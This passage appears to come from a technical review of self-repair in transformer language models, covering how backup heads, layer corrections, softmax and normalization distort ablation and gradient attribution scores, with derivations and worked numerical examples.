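
A few strong neurons are also only part of the layer's response to the ablation. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 60% of the layer's neurons barely change, while the other 40% change by small amounts in both directions and largely cancel out. The strongest compensators alone can add up to more than the head's entire direct effect, because other neurons change in the opposite direction. In Llama-7B, only the top-ranked neuron had a negative direct effect on average in the intact model, so erasure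 explains less of the compensation there.

### Compensation in larger models

Chinchilla 7B and Llama-7B are small by current standards, and compensation may not be equally strong at every size. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, using the name-completion task and six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. They zeroed heads that copy the right name, choosing how many to remove so that each model lost roughly 0.8 logits of direct effect. In most cases this meant removing several heads together.

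In the three smallest models, the gap between the right and wrong names grew a little. In the three largest, it shrank by 54% to 68% of the lost contribution. Much of the difference comes from copy suppression. The heads responsible for it lower the right name's lead by about 1.1 logits in the 410-million-parameter model but only 0.2 in the 12-billion one, so the larger model has much less suppression to release. Other attention heads also made up for less of the loss in the larger models. In the three smallest models, their net response was about as large as the loss that remained after the release of suppression, while in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters it was about a tenth of that loss.

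If this holds more widely, ablation scores are more distorted in small models than in large ones, and circuit research has relied heavily on small models. The evidence comes from a single template-based task, with one trained model per size. Gupta and colleagues also found that damaging heads had a larger effect in larger models of a second family, OPT, but they reduced the numerical precision of the heads' weights instead of removing the heads.

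### Why later layers would do the same work

Rushing and Nanda discuss a possible explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, which comes from research on image-recognition networks. It holds that each layer revises a provisional answer in the residual stream to reduce the remaining error, rather than many components each carrying out a fixed stage in a long chain of computation. Several heads in different layers may then be able to do the same job. The earliest one does it, and its output keeps the later ones from doing it again. If a researcher removes the first head, the information that triggers the job remains in the residual stream, where it can trigger the next capable head.

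This would produce compensation without any mechanism for detecting damage, and the name-completion circuit fits it fairly well. The backup name movers also copy names on general text, so they can copy names but don't do so on the test sentences. When Rushing and Nanda fed the backups the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups started to copy names. But that experiment is equivalent to zeroing every attention head and MLP layer in between, so it changes much more than whether the name movers are present.

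They also tested whether a head's output carries a signal that a job is complete. If it does, adding the output back into the head's own input should reduce the head's direct effect. In GPT-2 medium, the direct effect of head 21.1 fell in proportion to the amount added, over a range from one to five times its normal output. But the direct effect of other heads increased, and some heads showed a mixture of the two responses. The hypothesis does not predict how a given head will respond.

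*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of transformers that make predictions from tables of data, lists self-repair among the evidence for iterative inference. But the hypothesis is used here mainly to explain self-repair, so counting self-repair as independent evidence for it would be circular. Better evidence comes from intact models, where the correct token's logit builds up gradually over many layers.

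Some heads do not fit the hypothesis. Rushing and Nanda report, from informal observation, that later layers do not seem to compensate for the loss of previous-token heads, which attend to the token before the current one, or of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. The S-inhibition heads of the name-completion circuit are part of a chain of steps that must occur in order, and such chains are hard to repeat in every layer. Rushing and Nanda suggest that some jobs are too basic or too demanding for several heads to share. If they are right, ablation scores will be fairly accurate for heads that do these jobs and too low for heads whose jobs later layers can repeat, so comparing the scores will overstate the relative importance of the first kind.

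### Neighbouring blocks in intact models

If later layers routinely correct earlier ones, the corrections should be visible without an ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, looked for such corrections in seven families of open models. For about 100,000 tokens of text, they took the vector that each block adds to the residual stream (attention and MLP output together) and computed the cosine similarity between the vectors from every pair of blocks. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

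In five of the families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), neighbouring blocks partly opposed each other, most clearly in the first two-thirds of each model. Their similarity averaged about −0.2 and went as low as −0.4. Blocks further apart mostly wrote in perpendicular directions or reinforced each other. A similarity of −0.2 is large compared with chance. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, the similarity of two random vectors has a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. Real blocks write to fewer dimensions than that, so Patrawala and colleagues also compared neighbouring blocks on unrelated tokens, and found a standard deviation of 0.033. Their threshold for counting a correction, −0.1, is about three of these standard deviations below zero.

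The correlation could come from something else that affects both blocks. To rule this out, they rescaled the first block's contribution to the second block's input, from zero to twice its normal size. The second block's opposition grew almost linearly with the size of that contribution. When they removed the contribution, the second block often wrote in the same direction as what was missing, most strongly in early layers. If the second block had merely stopped opposing the first, the similarity between its output and the missing contribution would have risen only to zero. A positive similarity means that the second block supplies some of what is missing, although the experiment does not show whether the same mechanism causes both responses.

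The opposition is also selective. Patrawala and colleagues computed how the second block's output changes with small changes in its input, and split this response into separate directions in the residual stream. Each direction has a number λ, such that one unit written by the first block becomes 1 + λ units after the second. Many of the directions in which the first block wrote most strongly had λ near −1, so the second block removed nearly all of that content. Another group had λ near 0.5, so the second block strengthened that content by about half. The directions they analysed cover somewhat more than 15% of the variance in the first block's output.

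The factor 1 + λ shrinks gradient scores as well as ablation scores, because backpropagation passes through the second block. Content with λ = −1 gets a score near zero from both methods, unless the second block has also used it to compute something else. The direct effect ignores the second block and counts the same content in full. For blocks with many such corrections, a direct effect far above the ablation effect may therefore be due more to the weakness of the direct effect as a standard than to a flaw in the ablation.

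Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a block writes several candidate interpretations, and the next block removes those that do not fit the context. For the token "202" in "1,808,202", candidates might include "hundred", "thousand" and "million". Consistent with this, tokens whose meaning depends on context show more corrections. In Llama 3.1 8B, newlines average 12.4 corrections each, against 7.6 for the word "sustainability". They did not test the idea directly. The opposition develops during training, since it was absent from OLMo 7B after 5% of its training and visible after 21%. Normalization alone does not explain the opposition, because it persists in models that normalize in a different place.

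GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models do not show the pattern. Patrawala and colleagues point out that both designs include dropout, which may be the reason. Researchers have done much of their work on compensation using GPT-2, which lacks a form of opposition that most newer model families have.

### Recovering from damaged input

Researchers also attribute outputs to input tokens, often by masking a token and measuring how the output changes. This method also underestimates a token's importance if the model can infer the missing token from the others. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) studies how models recover from damaged input, and treats this as related to self-repair but distinct because the damage is outside the network.

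They trained two small transformers without MLP layers, one with 4 layers and one with 10, to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, using only intact sequences. In the tests they replaced some of the numbers with 0, but never the last one, and checked whether the model still gave the original continuation. The 10-layer model, which is almost perfect on intact sequences, was right 94.9% of the time with 10% of the numbers replaced, 67.0% with 30% and 22.6% with 50%.

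Each sequence in these tests had at least 40 numbers, so even the lowest rate removed four or more. Masking a single number would seldom change the answer, so a method that scores each number by whether the answer changes would rate almost all of them as unimportant, even though they are the only information the model has. Redundancy in the input lowers the masking scores here, just as redundancy in the network does when there are backup heads.

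To see where recovery takes place, Garg and Beck ran the 10-layer model on a damaged sequence and inserted internal values from a run on the intact one. In the first layer, inserting them at a damaged position changed the right answer's logit about 20 times as much as inserting them at an undamaged position. By the fourth or fifth layer, undamaged positions had the larger effect, and in the late layers nearly all of the effect was at the final position. Five pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters showed the same progression on science, reading comprehension and common-sense questions. A position's importance therefore depends on the layer at which the researcher intervenes.

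Garg and Beck also replaced the attention weights of 4, 6 or all 8 heads in one layer with uniform weights. With 30% of the numbers replaced, accuracy was 68.3%, 65.3% and 65.0%, compared with 67.0% without the ablation. They conclude that recovery does not depend on any particular set of heads within a layer. However, these figures are averages over all ten layers, so they could hide one layer that matters, and the other nine layers could compensate each time. Both small models were also trained with 10% dropout, so they had learned with some of their internal values missing, though never on damaged sequences.

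Gradient estimates were least accurate on the inputs where recovery failed. These are the inputs where damage changes the answer, so attribution scores matter most for them. Garg and Beck moved the internal value at the final position in steps from its intact state to its damaged one, and compared the actual change in the logit with the first-order estimate. The estimate was close a quarter of the way along, but over the full distance its error was about eight times as large for failed inputs as for recovered ones.

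### What removing one component at a time leaves out

These surveys measure net compensation. If one later component makes up 0.4 of a loss while another breaks and adds 0.3 to it, the survey records a compensation of 0.1. Gupta and colleagues may have found such a case in their 12-billion-parameter model, where the net response of the other attention heads to the removal was only 0.07 logits. When they held selected backup heads at their values from the intact run, the loss at the output grew by about 0.30 logits, so the backups were compensating for much more than the net figure. Opposing changes in other heads could explain the difference, but Gupta and colleagues have not yet tested this.

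The surveys also use the direct effect as their standard of comparison, which misses components that act only through others, as in the OR circuit. Rushing and Nanda call this a strong limitation of their work. McGrath and colleagues raise a related doubt about their own result. When attention layer 18 is ablated, layer 20 makes up for part of what layer 18 would have added to the logit. But layer 18 may also have written information that later layers use, and the experiment does not show whether layer 20 replaces that too. Ablating several layers together could settle this. The surveys also miss backups that become active only when several heads fail at once.

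Rushing and Nanda's reassurance about circuit discovery depends on importance being heavy-tailed, with a few components mattering far more than the rest. Suppose two heads have true effects of 2.0 and 1.5 on a task, and the others are all below 0.05. If compensation hides 70% of each effect, the two heads still score 0.6 and 0.45, and any sensible threshold will include them. McGrath and colleagues similarly argue that automated searches keep some signal as long as compensation is incomplete.

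The argument holds only if the gap between important and unimportant components is wide and the model does not almost fully compensate for losing the important ones. Rushing and Nanda assert that the gap is wide but do not measure it across the components of a circuit. McGrath and colleagues conclude from their own data that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation, which would narrow the measured gap by reducing the effects of ablating the most important components. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that compensation can be complete, or more than complete, on narrow sets of prompts, which circuit researchers mostly use. Compensation for the name movers in GPT-2 small was nearly complete.

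## Proofs for two operations: softmax and normalization

Most of the compensation in these surveys came from later components that changed their output. But Rushing and Nanda also found it for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where only the final normalization could compensate. The softmax inside an attention head and the normalization of the residual stream can both offset a disturbance without any backup component. Attention weights always sum to one, and a normalized vector always has the same length, so shrinking one contribution enlarges the others. A few lines of algebra give the effect of each operation on an attribution score.

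### How the softmax hides an attention score

*GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025), the first version of a paper on interaction-aware backpropagation, describes compensation inside a single attention head, which it calls attention self-repair. This occurs when a head attends strongly to several positions whose value vectors carry similar information. If one position's attention score falls, the softmax gives more weight to the others, and the head's output hardly changes.

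Take one head at one token position. Let aⱼ be its attention score for position j, sⱼ the attention weight and Vⱼ the value vector. The head computes

sⱼ = exp(aⱼ) / Σₖ exp(aₖ)

o = Σₖ sₖVₖ

Let z be the output of interest, such as a logit, and let gⱼ = ∂z/∂sⱼ. This weight gradient is the rate at which z changes as the weight on position j increases, with all other weights held fixed. It equals the dot product of ∂z/∂o with Vⱼ, so it depends on both the value vector at position j and how changes in o affect z.

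In reality no weight can change alone. A small increase in aⱼ raises sⱼ at the rate sⱼ(1 − sⱼ) and lowers every other weight sₖ at the rate sⱼsₖ. Adding up the consequences for z gives

∂z/∂aⱼ = gⱼsⱼ(1 − sⱼ) − Σₖ≠ⱼ gₖsⱼsₖ

Because the weights sum to one, 1 − sⱼ is the sum of all the other weights. Substituting that sum for 1 − sⱼ and collecting terms gives

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

The sum can include j itself, since that term is zero. It contains only differences between weight gradients, so a position's attention score matters to the extent that the position is more useful than the ones it takes weight from. If they are all equally useful, the score's gradient is zero, even if gⱼ is large.

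Let I be the set of positions with a weight above some small threshold ε. By the paper's proposition, if gⱼ has roughly the same value c for every position j in I, then the gradient of z with respect to each of their attention scores is close to zero. This is because the differences gⱼ − gₖ nearly vanish when k is in I, and the weights sₖ are small when k is outside I.

The last step needs the weights outside I to be small in total as well as individually. If the weight gradients in I are exactly equal, the formula reduces to

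∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ · m · (c − ḡ)

where m is the total weight outside I and ḡ is the weighted average of g there. A thousand positions with a weight of 0.0005 each would all fall below a threshold of 0.01, yet together they would hold half of the head's attention. The gradient could then be substantial.

The value vectors can differ as long as they affect z equally, so two positions can be interchangeable for one output token but not for another.

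### A worked example

Suppose a head attends to three positions with attention scores (4, 4, 0) and values (1, 1, 0), and let z be its output. An ablation sets one or both of the large scores to 0.

| Attention scores | Attention weights | Output | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 0 | 0.495, 0.495, 0.009 | 0.991 | – |
| 0, 4, 0 | 0.018, 0.965, 0.018 | 0.982 | 0.009 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.324 |

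When the first score drops, the softmax multiplies both remaining weights by about 1.95. Nearly all of the freed weight goes to the second position, which holds the same value as the first. The falls from the two single ablations total 0.017, while the joint ablation produces a fall of 0.324, about 19 times as much.

The gradient with respect to the first position's attention weight is 1, as large as for any position here. But the gradient with respect to its attention score is only 0.495 × 0.009 × (1 − 0), or about 0.0045. Attribution patching multiplies this gradient by the change in the score, so it predicts a fall of 4 × 0.0045 = 0.018, twice the true effect of the single ablation. A more accurate approximation would lower the estimate to 0.009, further from the joint effect.

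Changing the second value from 1 to 0 removes the compensation. The scores are still (4, 4, 0) and the softmax moves the same amount of weight to the second position, but weight there now adds nothing to the output. The gradient for the first score rises from 0.0045 to 0.25, and setting that score to 0 lowers the output by 0.478.

Redundancy can involve more than two positions, so removing a pair is not always enough to reveal it. With scores (4, 4, 4, 0) and values (1, 1, 1, 0), setting two of the large scores to 0 lowers the output by only 0.011, because the third position then gets most of the attention weight. Setting all three to 0 lowers it by 0.244, so a test on pairs would miss most of the redundancy.

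The size of the joint effect also depends on how we define removing a score. Adding the same number to every attention score leaves the weights unchanged, so a score of 0 has no fixed meaning. The head behaves exactly the same with scores (14, 14, 10) as with (4, 4, 0). Setting one of the 14s to 0 still lowers the output by 0.009, but setting both to 0 now lowers it by 0.991, because the third position receives nearly all the weight. The joint effect is much larger than the single effect in both cases, but the ratio between them differs.

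### A different failure with the same symptom

A near-zero attention gradient can also come from saturation, a problem Kramár and colleagues describe. Suppose a head attends to two positions with scores (8, 0) and values (1, 0). The first position gets 99.97% of the weight. Because the second has so little, a small change in the first score barely shifts the weights, and the gradient for that score is only about 0.0003. But setting the score to 0 lowers the output by about 0.5.

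With saturation, only the gradient misses the important score, but in attention self-repair a single ablation misses it too. Kramár and colleagues correct for saturation by recomputing the softmax with the replaced key or query and using gradients only from the attention weights onwards. This recovers the full 0.5 in the example with saturation. In the example with two redundant positions, it gives 0.009, exactly the result of the single ablation, so correcting for saturation can leave the self-repair problem unsolved.

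### Which components lose credit

The gradient of an attention score passes back to the query and key that produced it, and to everything that helped produce them. If the gradient for aⱼ is near zero, so is the gradient for the key at position j, and an earlier component that made the head attend to that position gets almost no credit through this route. Edin and colleagues conclude that both perturbation and gradient methods underestimate all components that act through keys and queries.

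The value route is unaffected because the gradient with respect to Vⱼ, which is sⱼ · ∂z/∂o, contains no differences between positions. Components that supply the information a head copies therefore keep their scores, but components that determine which positions the head attends to may lose theirs. An attribution map could then omit much of the reason the information moved.

The conclusion of Edin and colleagues about ablation holds best when removing a component changes only one attention score. But a query affects all of a head's scores at its position. If an earlier component supplies the part of the query that matches both keys, removing it sets both large scores to 0, and the output in the example falls by the full 0.324. The same can happen when a researcher removes a component at every token position, because this may change both keys. For such a component, the gradient estimate adds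 the two small contributions and predicts a fall of only 0.036, so ablation is right and the gradient is too low by a factor of nine.

Edin and colleagues acknowledge that their own correction, which computes gradients at a higher softmax temperature, has the converse limitation. It assumes that a disturbance affects all the interacting scores. If a component influences only one of them, removing it really does make little difference.

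They still consider a low score wrong for positions that were already contributing. Their argument uses an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner at the same moment. Both are responsible for his death, even though either shot alone would have killed him. By the same reasoning, the two redundant positions deserve credit because each supplies half of the output, while a backup head that starts to contribute only after an ablation deserves none. The argument holds only for a researcher who wants to know what produced the output. For one who wants to know what would happen if a single score changed, the single ablation already gives the right answer.

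### How often the conditions hold in real models

Whether real attention heads meet the assumption is an empirical question. Edin and colleagues looked for cases in instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, on datasets whose inputs average between 78 tokens (posts from Twitter) and 1,184 tokens (questions about Wikipedia articles). They examined each head's attention weights at each token position and counted a case if it met three conditions:

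- At least one weight is among the most important 1%, ranked by gⱼsⱼ.
- At least two positions have a weight above 0.01.
- Across those positions, the standard deviation of gⱼ is less than 0.1 times its mean.

The last condition is used in place of the proposition's assumption. Two positions with weight gradients of 1.0 and 1.1 would meet the condition, but two with gradients of 1.0 and 1.3 would not.

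They found between 65 and 1,200 cases per input on average, depending on the model and dataset. That is a lot for anyone who wants to explain a single output, but few compared with the number of places a case could occur. Llama-3.2 1B has 512 attention heads, so it computes about 172,000 sets of attention weights for an input of 336 tokens, the average length in the fact-checking dataset FEVER. Even 1,200 cases would be less than 1% of those. The share of cases among sets that meet the first condition would be more useful, because a case matters only where the attention matters, but it can't be calculated from the counts alone.

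The team then compared joint and single ablations. In Llama-3.2 1B on FEVER, removing the two largest attention scores together had a consistently larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each separately. They report similar results for other models and datasets, and for removing three scores at once. When they relaxed the third threshold from 0.1 to 0.2, they found additional cases, which showed weaker compensation.

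This comparison is weaker evidence than it may seem because Edin and colleagues selected heads whose important positions have similar weight gradients, and the formula already implies that such positions can replace each other. For these heads, a gap between joint and single effects follows from the algebra whenever the removed scores hold most of the weight. The new information is how often trained models meet these conditions. The comparison does not establish how large the gap would be in a random sample of important heads.

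The proof also requires the selected positions to hold nearly all of the head's attention, but the published procedure does not check this, so some cases could have many small weights elsewhere and a gradient well above zero. As written, any set of positions with a negative average g also meets the third condition, because the ratio is then below 0.1 no matter how much g varies. The first condition makes this less likely but does not rule it out, and the team's code may handle it differently.

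The experiment also did not measure the effect on the model's final output. To isolate the softmax, it held each gₖ fixed and computed the change in Σₖ gₖsₖ instead of running the rest of the model, so no later component could compensate. But a large joint effect inside one head may shrink or grow before it reaches the logits, and other heads may carry the same information. The counts therefore cannot be used to estimate how much credit a typical component loses.

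### How normalization restores a logit

Normalization requires no redundant content. Rushing and Nanda derive its effect for a last-layer head of the kind found in Pythia-1B. Let r be the final residual stream, L the row of the unembedding matrix for the correct token, and S the divisor of the final normalization, which is proportional to the length of r. Then

logit = (r · L) / S

An ablation changes the head's output by Δh and the divisor from S to S′. The new logit is

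logit′ = (r · L + Δh · L) / S′

In the intact run, r · L equals S times the logit. The change in the head's direct effect, measured with the original divisor, is ΔDE = (Δh · L) / S. Substituting both and subtracting the original logit gives

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

The second term is the expected loss, slightly rescaled. The first term rescales everything that the whole model has written in favour of the token. If the ablation shortens the residual stream, S′ is smaller than S and the first term is positive for any token with a positive logit. (The derivation leaves out the constant that some models add after dividing, which the ablation does not change.)

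Suppose the logit is 15, the head has a direct effect of 0.5, and the replacement output has none, so that ΔDE = −0.5. Let S/S′ be 1.02. Then

Δlogit = 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21

The logit falls by 0.21 where the direct effect predicts 0.5. A 2% change in the divisor has offset 58% of the head's contribution, because the 2% applies to the whole logit and not just to the head's part of it. Using the definition of self-repair as Δlogit − ΔDE, the formula simplifies to

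self-repair = (S/S′ − 1) · (logit + ΔDE)

which gives 0.02 × 14.5 = 0.29. Compensation of this kind grows with the logit, so it is strongest for tokens that the model already favours. It is also independent of how much the head itself contributed, apart from the small ΔDE term. With the same logit and ratio, removing any head with a direct effect below about 0.29 would raise the logit, and an ablation study would record a helpful head as a harmful one.

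### Why ablation shortens the residual stream

Replacing a head's output h with zero changes the squared length of the residual stream from ‖r‖² to

‖r − h‖² = ‖r‖² − 2(r · h) + ‖h‖²

The stream gets shorter if r · h is more than half of ‖h‖². This holds when h points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, or even at right angles to it. Rushing and Nanda suggest that components often agree on the tokens where a head has a high direct effect. On those tokens, the head is strongly predicting the correct token, and other components probably are too.

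The head's output only needs to align loosely with the stream. If the stream has length 10 and the head's output has length 1, a cosine similarity of 0.244 between them is enough for a ratio of 1.02. Resample ablation raises the ratio less because it replaces the removed output with another one. If the replacement also has length 1 and is perpendicular to everything else, the ratio is only 1.015, and the logit in the example falls by 0.29 instead of 0.21.

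Measurements on head 11.2 of Pythia-160M follow this order. On the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was highest, Rushing and Nanda found S/S′ above 1 in 90.66% of cases under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. They chose this head because it demonstrates the effect well, so the percentages may not be typical. In one GPT-2 small head, though, all three types of ablation changed the divisor by similar amounts.

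They also found that zero-ablating a single last-layer head can shorten the residual stream by about 5%, which gives a ratio of about 1.05. In the example with a logit of 15 and a direct effect of 0.5, removing the head would then raise the logit by about 0.26. Rushing and Nanda observed such increases for another last-layer head in Pythia-160M.

The shrinkage comes from deleting the component. Ahmad and colleagues point out that replacing its value with one from an opposite prompt can instead lengthen the stream, if the new output is large enough. Normalization then shrinks the remaining logits, which makes the component look more important.

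### What rescaling can and cannot repair

Ignoring any constant term, a change in the final divisor multiplies all of a position's logits by the same positive number, so it cannot change their order. If an ablation puts "John" above "Mary", normalization widens or narrows the gap but cannot put "Mary" back on top. This form of compensation therefore affects measures based on logits or probabilities, but not measures based on whether the top answer is right.

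Measuring the difference between two logits reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The rescaling adds (S/S′ − 1) times the original difference, so if S/S′ is 1.02 and the two tokens' logits differ by 10, it restores 0.2. Rushing and Nanda note that this is a considerable fraction of a head's direct effect, since a direct effect of 1 is already substantial in many models. The rescaling restores less when the two logits are closer together.

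This helps explain why studies differ in how much self-repair they attribute to normalization. Rushing and Nanda added up the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLP layers, and attributed the remaining self-repair, around 30%, to the final normalization. They present this estimate as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise figure.

Limiting each token's value to between 0 and 100% can distort the average. Suppose normalization offsets 250% of a head's direct effect on three tokens and makes the loss 20% worse on seven others. With the limit, three values become 100% and seven become 0%, so the average is 30%. Without it, the average is 61%. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that their result could partly mean that normalization more than offsets the head in 30% of cases, which is very different from offsetting 30% of its effect in every case. Averages for a layer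 also hide large differences between its heads.

The paper is also unclear about what the 30% is a share of. The calculation divides by the head's direct effect, but elsewhere Rushing and Nanda describe normalization as explaining up to about 30% of self-repair. These shares are equal only if self-repair restores the whole direct effect. If all mechanisms together restored 60% of the direct effect and normalization restored 30%, normalization would account for half of the self-repair.

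Later estimates are smaller. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they audited to renormalization, and Gupta and colleagues find that it restores at most 0.21 logits in GPT-2 XL. Gupta and colleagues measured a logit difference of roughly 4.6. A ratio of 1.02 would restore only 0.09 logits for that difference, compared with 0.30 for a single logit of 15.

Normalization does not account for the backup heads in GPT-2 small either. Gong and colleagues removed the name mover heads while holding every normalization divisor at its value from the intact run. The effect of the known backup heads still grew by 81% as much as it did when the divisors could change. So rescaling accounts for about a fifth of the backups' apparent response, and most of the response is a real change in what the heads do.

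Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that self-repair was a dedicated function of the model. The normalization result made them more cautious, because in this case compensation is a by-product of how an ablation changes a vector's length. They recommend either freezing the divisor during ablation or avoiding zero ablation.

### The gradient of a normalized logit

Normalization lowers gradient scores as well, even though a gradient involves no actual deletion. Backpropagation takes into account that a small change in a component also changes the divisor. Differentiating (r · L) / S and multiplying by a component's output h gives its score relative to zero:

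score = DE − logit · (r · h) / ‖r‖²

The fraction is the component's share of the residual stream's squared length. In the example with a stream of length 10, the share is 0.0244, so the score is 0.5 − 15 × 0.0244, or about 0.13. The direct effect is 0.5 and zero ablation gives 0.21, so the gradient underestimates the head more than ablation does. The gradient omits the ‖h‖² term, which limits how far the stream shrinks when the whole output is removed. The correction by Edin and colleagues treats the divisor as a constant during backpropagation, which removes the second term and restores the score to 0.5.

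A component with no direct effect on the token still gets a negative score if its output points along the stream. If it had the same share of the length, its score would be −0.37, even though it opposes the token only by lengthening the vector.

Across all components, including the original token encoding, these scores sum to zero. The direct effects sum to the logit, the shares sum to one, and the two totals cancel. This happens because doubling every component's output would leave the normalized vector unchanged. Similarly, raising every attention score by the same amount doesn't change the softmax weights, so the gradients for a head's attention scores also sum to zero. In the example with scores (4, 4, 0), the gradients are 0.0045, 0.0045 and −0.0090. These sums therefore contain no information about how much the components contribute together, even when they produce the entire output.

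## Where gradients and ablations part ways

The softmax and the final normalization can lower gradient scores and ablation scores by different amounts, because a gradient measures the response to an infinitesimal change in a component, while an ablation replaces the component's whole output. The scores agree if the rest of the network responds to large and small changes in the same proportion. The gradient score is higher if the network compensates only for large changes, and lower if the model's output is flat near the component's current value but falls further away from it.

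### Saturation

Suppose two components have outputs x₁ and x₂, both equal to 1, and the model computes

y = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

The sum of x₁ and x₂ is 2, but y cannot exceed 1. A small change in x₁ leaves the sum above 1, so the gradient is 0. Setting x₁ to 0 leaves the sum at 1, so ablating x₁ alone doesn't change y either. The same holds for x₂. Setting both to 0 lowers y from 1 to 0, which makes this a continuous version of the earlier OR circuit.

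Researchers described this problem for network inputs years before they studied it in transformer components. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar et al., 2016) pointed out that a neuron that is not firing has a gradient of zero even when its inactivity carries information. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan et al., 2016) added that a whole network can saturate, so that an important input has a tiny gradient. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar et al., 2017) drew the function above as a small network and noted that changing one input at a time also fails on it.

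Their method, DeepLIFT, replaces slopes with ratios of finite changes, measured from a reference input. With a reference of (0, 0), the sum rises by 2 and y rises by 1, so DeepLIFT assigns half a unit of credit to each unit of input, and each component scores 0.5. Redundancy still lowers the individual scores. In an example from the 2016 paper, an input that saturates the output alone scores 0.5, but only 0.25 when a second input of the same strength is present.

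*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines a formal requirement called sensitivity. If an input differs from a baseline in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero score. The paper's counterexample for gradients is f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) at x = 2. The output rises from 0 at the baseline x = 0 to 1 at x = 2, but the gradient at x = 2 is 0. Ablating x to 0 gives the correct score of 1.

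When two components are redundant, giving both a score of zero violates completeness, which requires the scores to add up to the difference between the two outputs. It does not violate sensitivity, a weaker requirement, because changing either component alone does not change the output.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to meet both requirements. The method averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x:

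IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For min(1, x₁ + x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0), the line passes through the points (α, α). The slope with respect to each component is 1 until α reaches 0.5, and 0 after that. The average slope is 0.5, so each component scores 0.5, and the two scores add up to the joint effect of 1.

Integrated gradients works here because the path moves both components together. If only x₁ moves from 0 to 1 while x₂ stays at 1, the slope is 0 throughout, so the score is also 0. In general, integrating the slope along a path gives the exact change in output between its endpoints, so integrated gradients for a component that moves alone equals the effect of ablating it. The method therefore corrects the gradient's error in predicting the ablation, but it can correct for compensation only if the path also moves the compensating components.

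Even then, how credit is divided depends on the path. If x₁ rises to 1 before x₂ starts to rise, x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives interchangeable inputs equal scores. Components that are not interchangeable can still score 0, as the table below shows for two more functions. Each cell gives the scores of x₁ and x₂, in that order, with a baseline of (0, 0).

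| Function | Values | Gradient × value | Single ablation | Integrated gradients | Joint ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, x₁ + x₂) | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |
| max(x₁, x₂) | 1, 0.8 | 1, 0 | 0.2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| min(x₁, x₂) | 1, 3 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |

*IG2* (2024), a paper on alternative paths, discusses the max function. In its example, x₂ would supply 0.8 if x₁ were removed, but integrated gradients give x₂ no credit because it is smaller than x₁ at every point on their straight-line path. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the min function, where removing x₂ eliminates the whole output but integrated gradients give x₂ a score of 0. Shapley values, which average over the two possible orders of adding the inputs, would give each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the integrated gradients and Shapley answers somewhat subjective.

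Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, applied integrated gradients to finding circuits. They blend the input embeddings of the original and contrasting prompts in five steps and compute the gradients at each step. The average of these gradients then replaces the single gradient used in edge attribution patching. Because the blending happens at the input, all components change together.

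Five steps are a coarse approximation. For min(1, x₁ + x₂), two of the five evenly spaced points have a slope of 1 and three have a slope of 0, so each component would score 0.4 instead of 0.5. *EAP-GP* (2025) argues that the straight path still passes through saturated regions and builds a path that avoids them.

Hanna and colleagues tested their version on six tasks in GPT-2 small. Its scores correlated with actual patching scores at above 0.8 on every task, always better than the plain gradient version. But its estimation error was not consistently lower, and its ranking of all connections agreed less well with the ranking from patching. We should partly expect this, because comparing a method with single patching counts credit for redundant components as error. In the first row of the table, for example, single patching gives 0 and integrated gradients give 0.5.

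But moving everything together did not work as well as patching on the name-completion task. With the logit difference as the metric, circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits built from patching scores soon passed 80%.

### When the gradient gives the higher score

Now let x be the output of a main component, and let a backup stay silent until x drops below 1 and then fill the gap:

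y = x + max(0, 1 − x)

At x = 1.2, the backup contributes nothing and the slope is 1, so gradient times value gives 1.2. Setting x to 0 brings in the backup, which supplies 1, so y falls by only 0.2. The gradient score is six times the ablation score. Integrated gradients from 0 to 1.2 also give 0.2, because the slope is 0 until x reaches 1.

The gradient score of 1.2 overstates the component's importance compared with the ablation score. But 1.2 is also the component's direct effect, and the joint effect of removing the component and its backup. The gradient matches these effects because an infinitesimal change is too small to trigger the backup. The match is lucky, though, because it depends on the value of x. At x = 0.99 the backup is already active and the gradient score is 0, while at x = 1.01 the gradient score is 1.01. The ablation score rises only from 0 to 0.01 between these two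 points.

The same function can also be written as 1 + max(0, x − 1), which is a constant plus a neuron with a threshold, with no backup. Shrikumar and colleagues used such a neuron with a threshold of 10. When the input is just above the threshold, at 10 + ε, the output is only ε, but gradient times input credits the input with 10 + ε, which overstates its contribution by any standard. A researcher who can change only x cannot tell whether the function contains a threshold or a backup.

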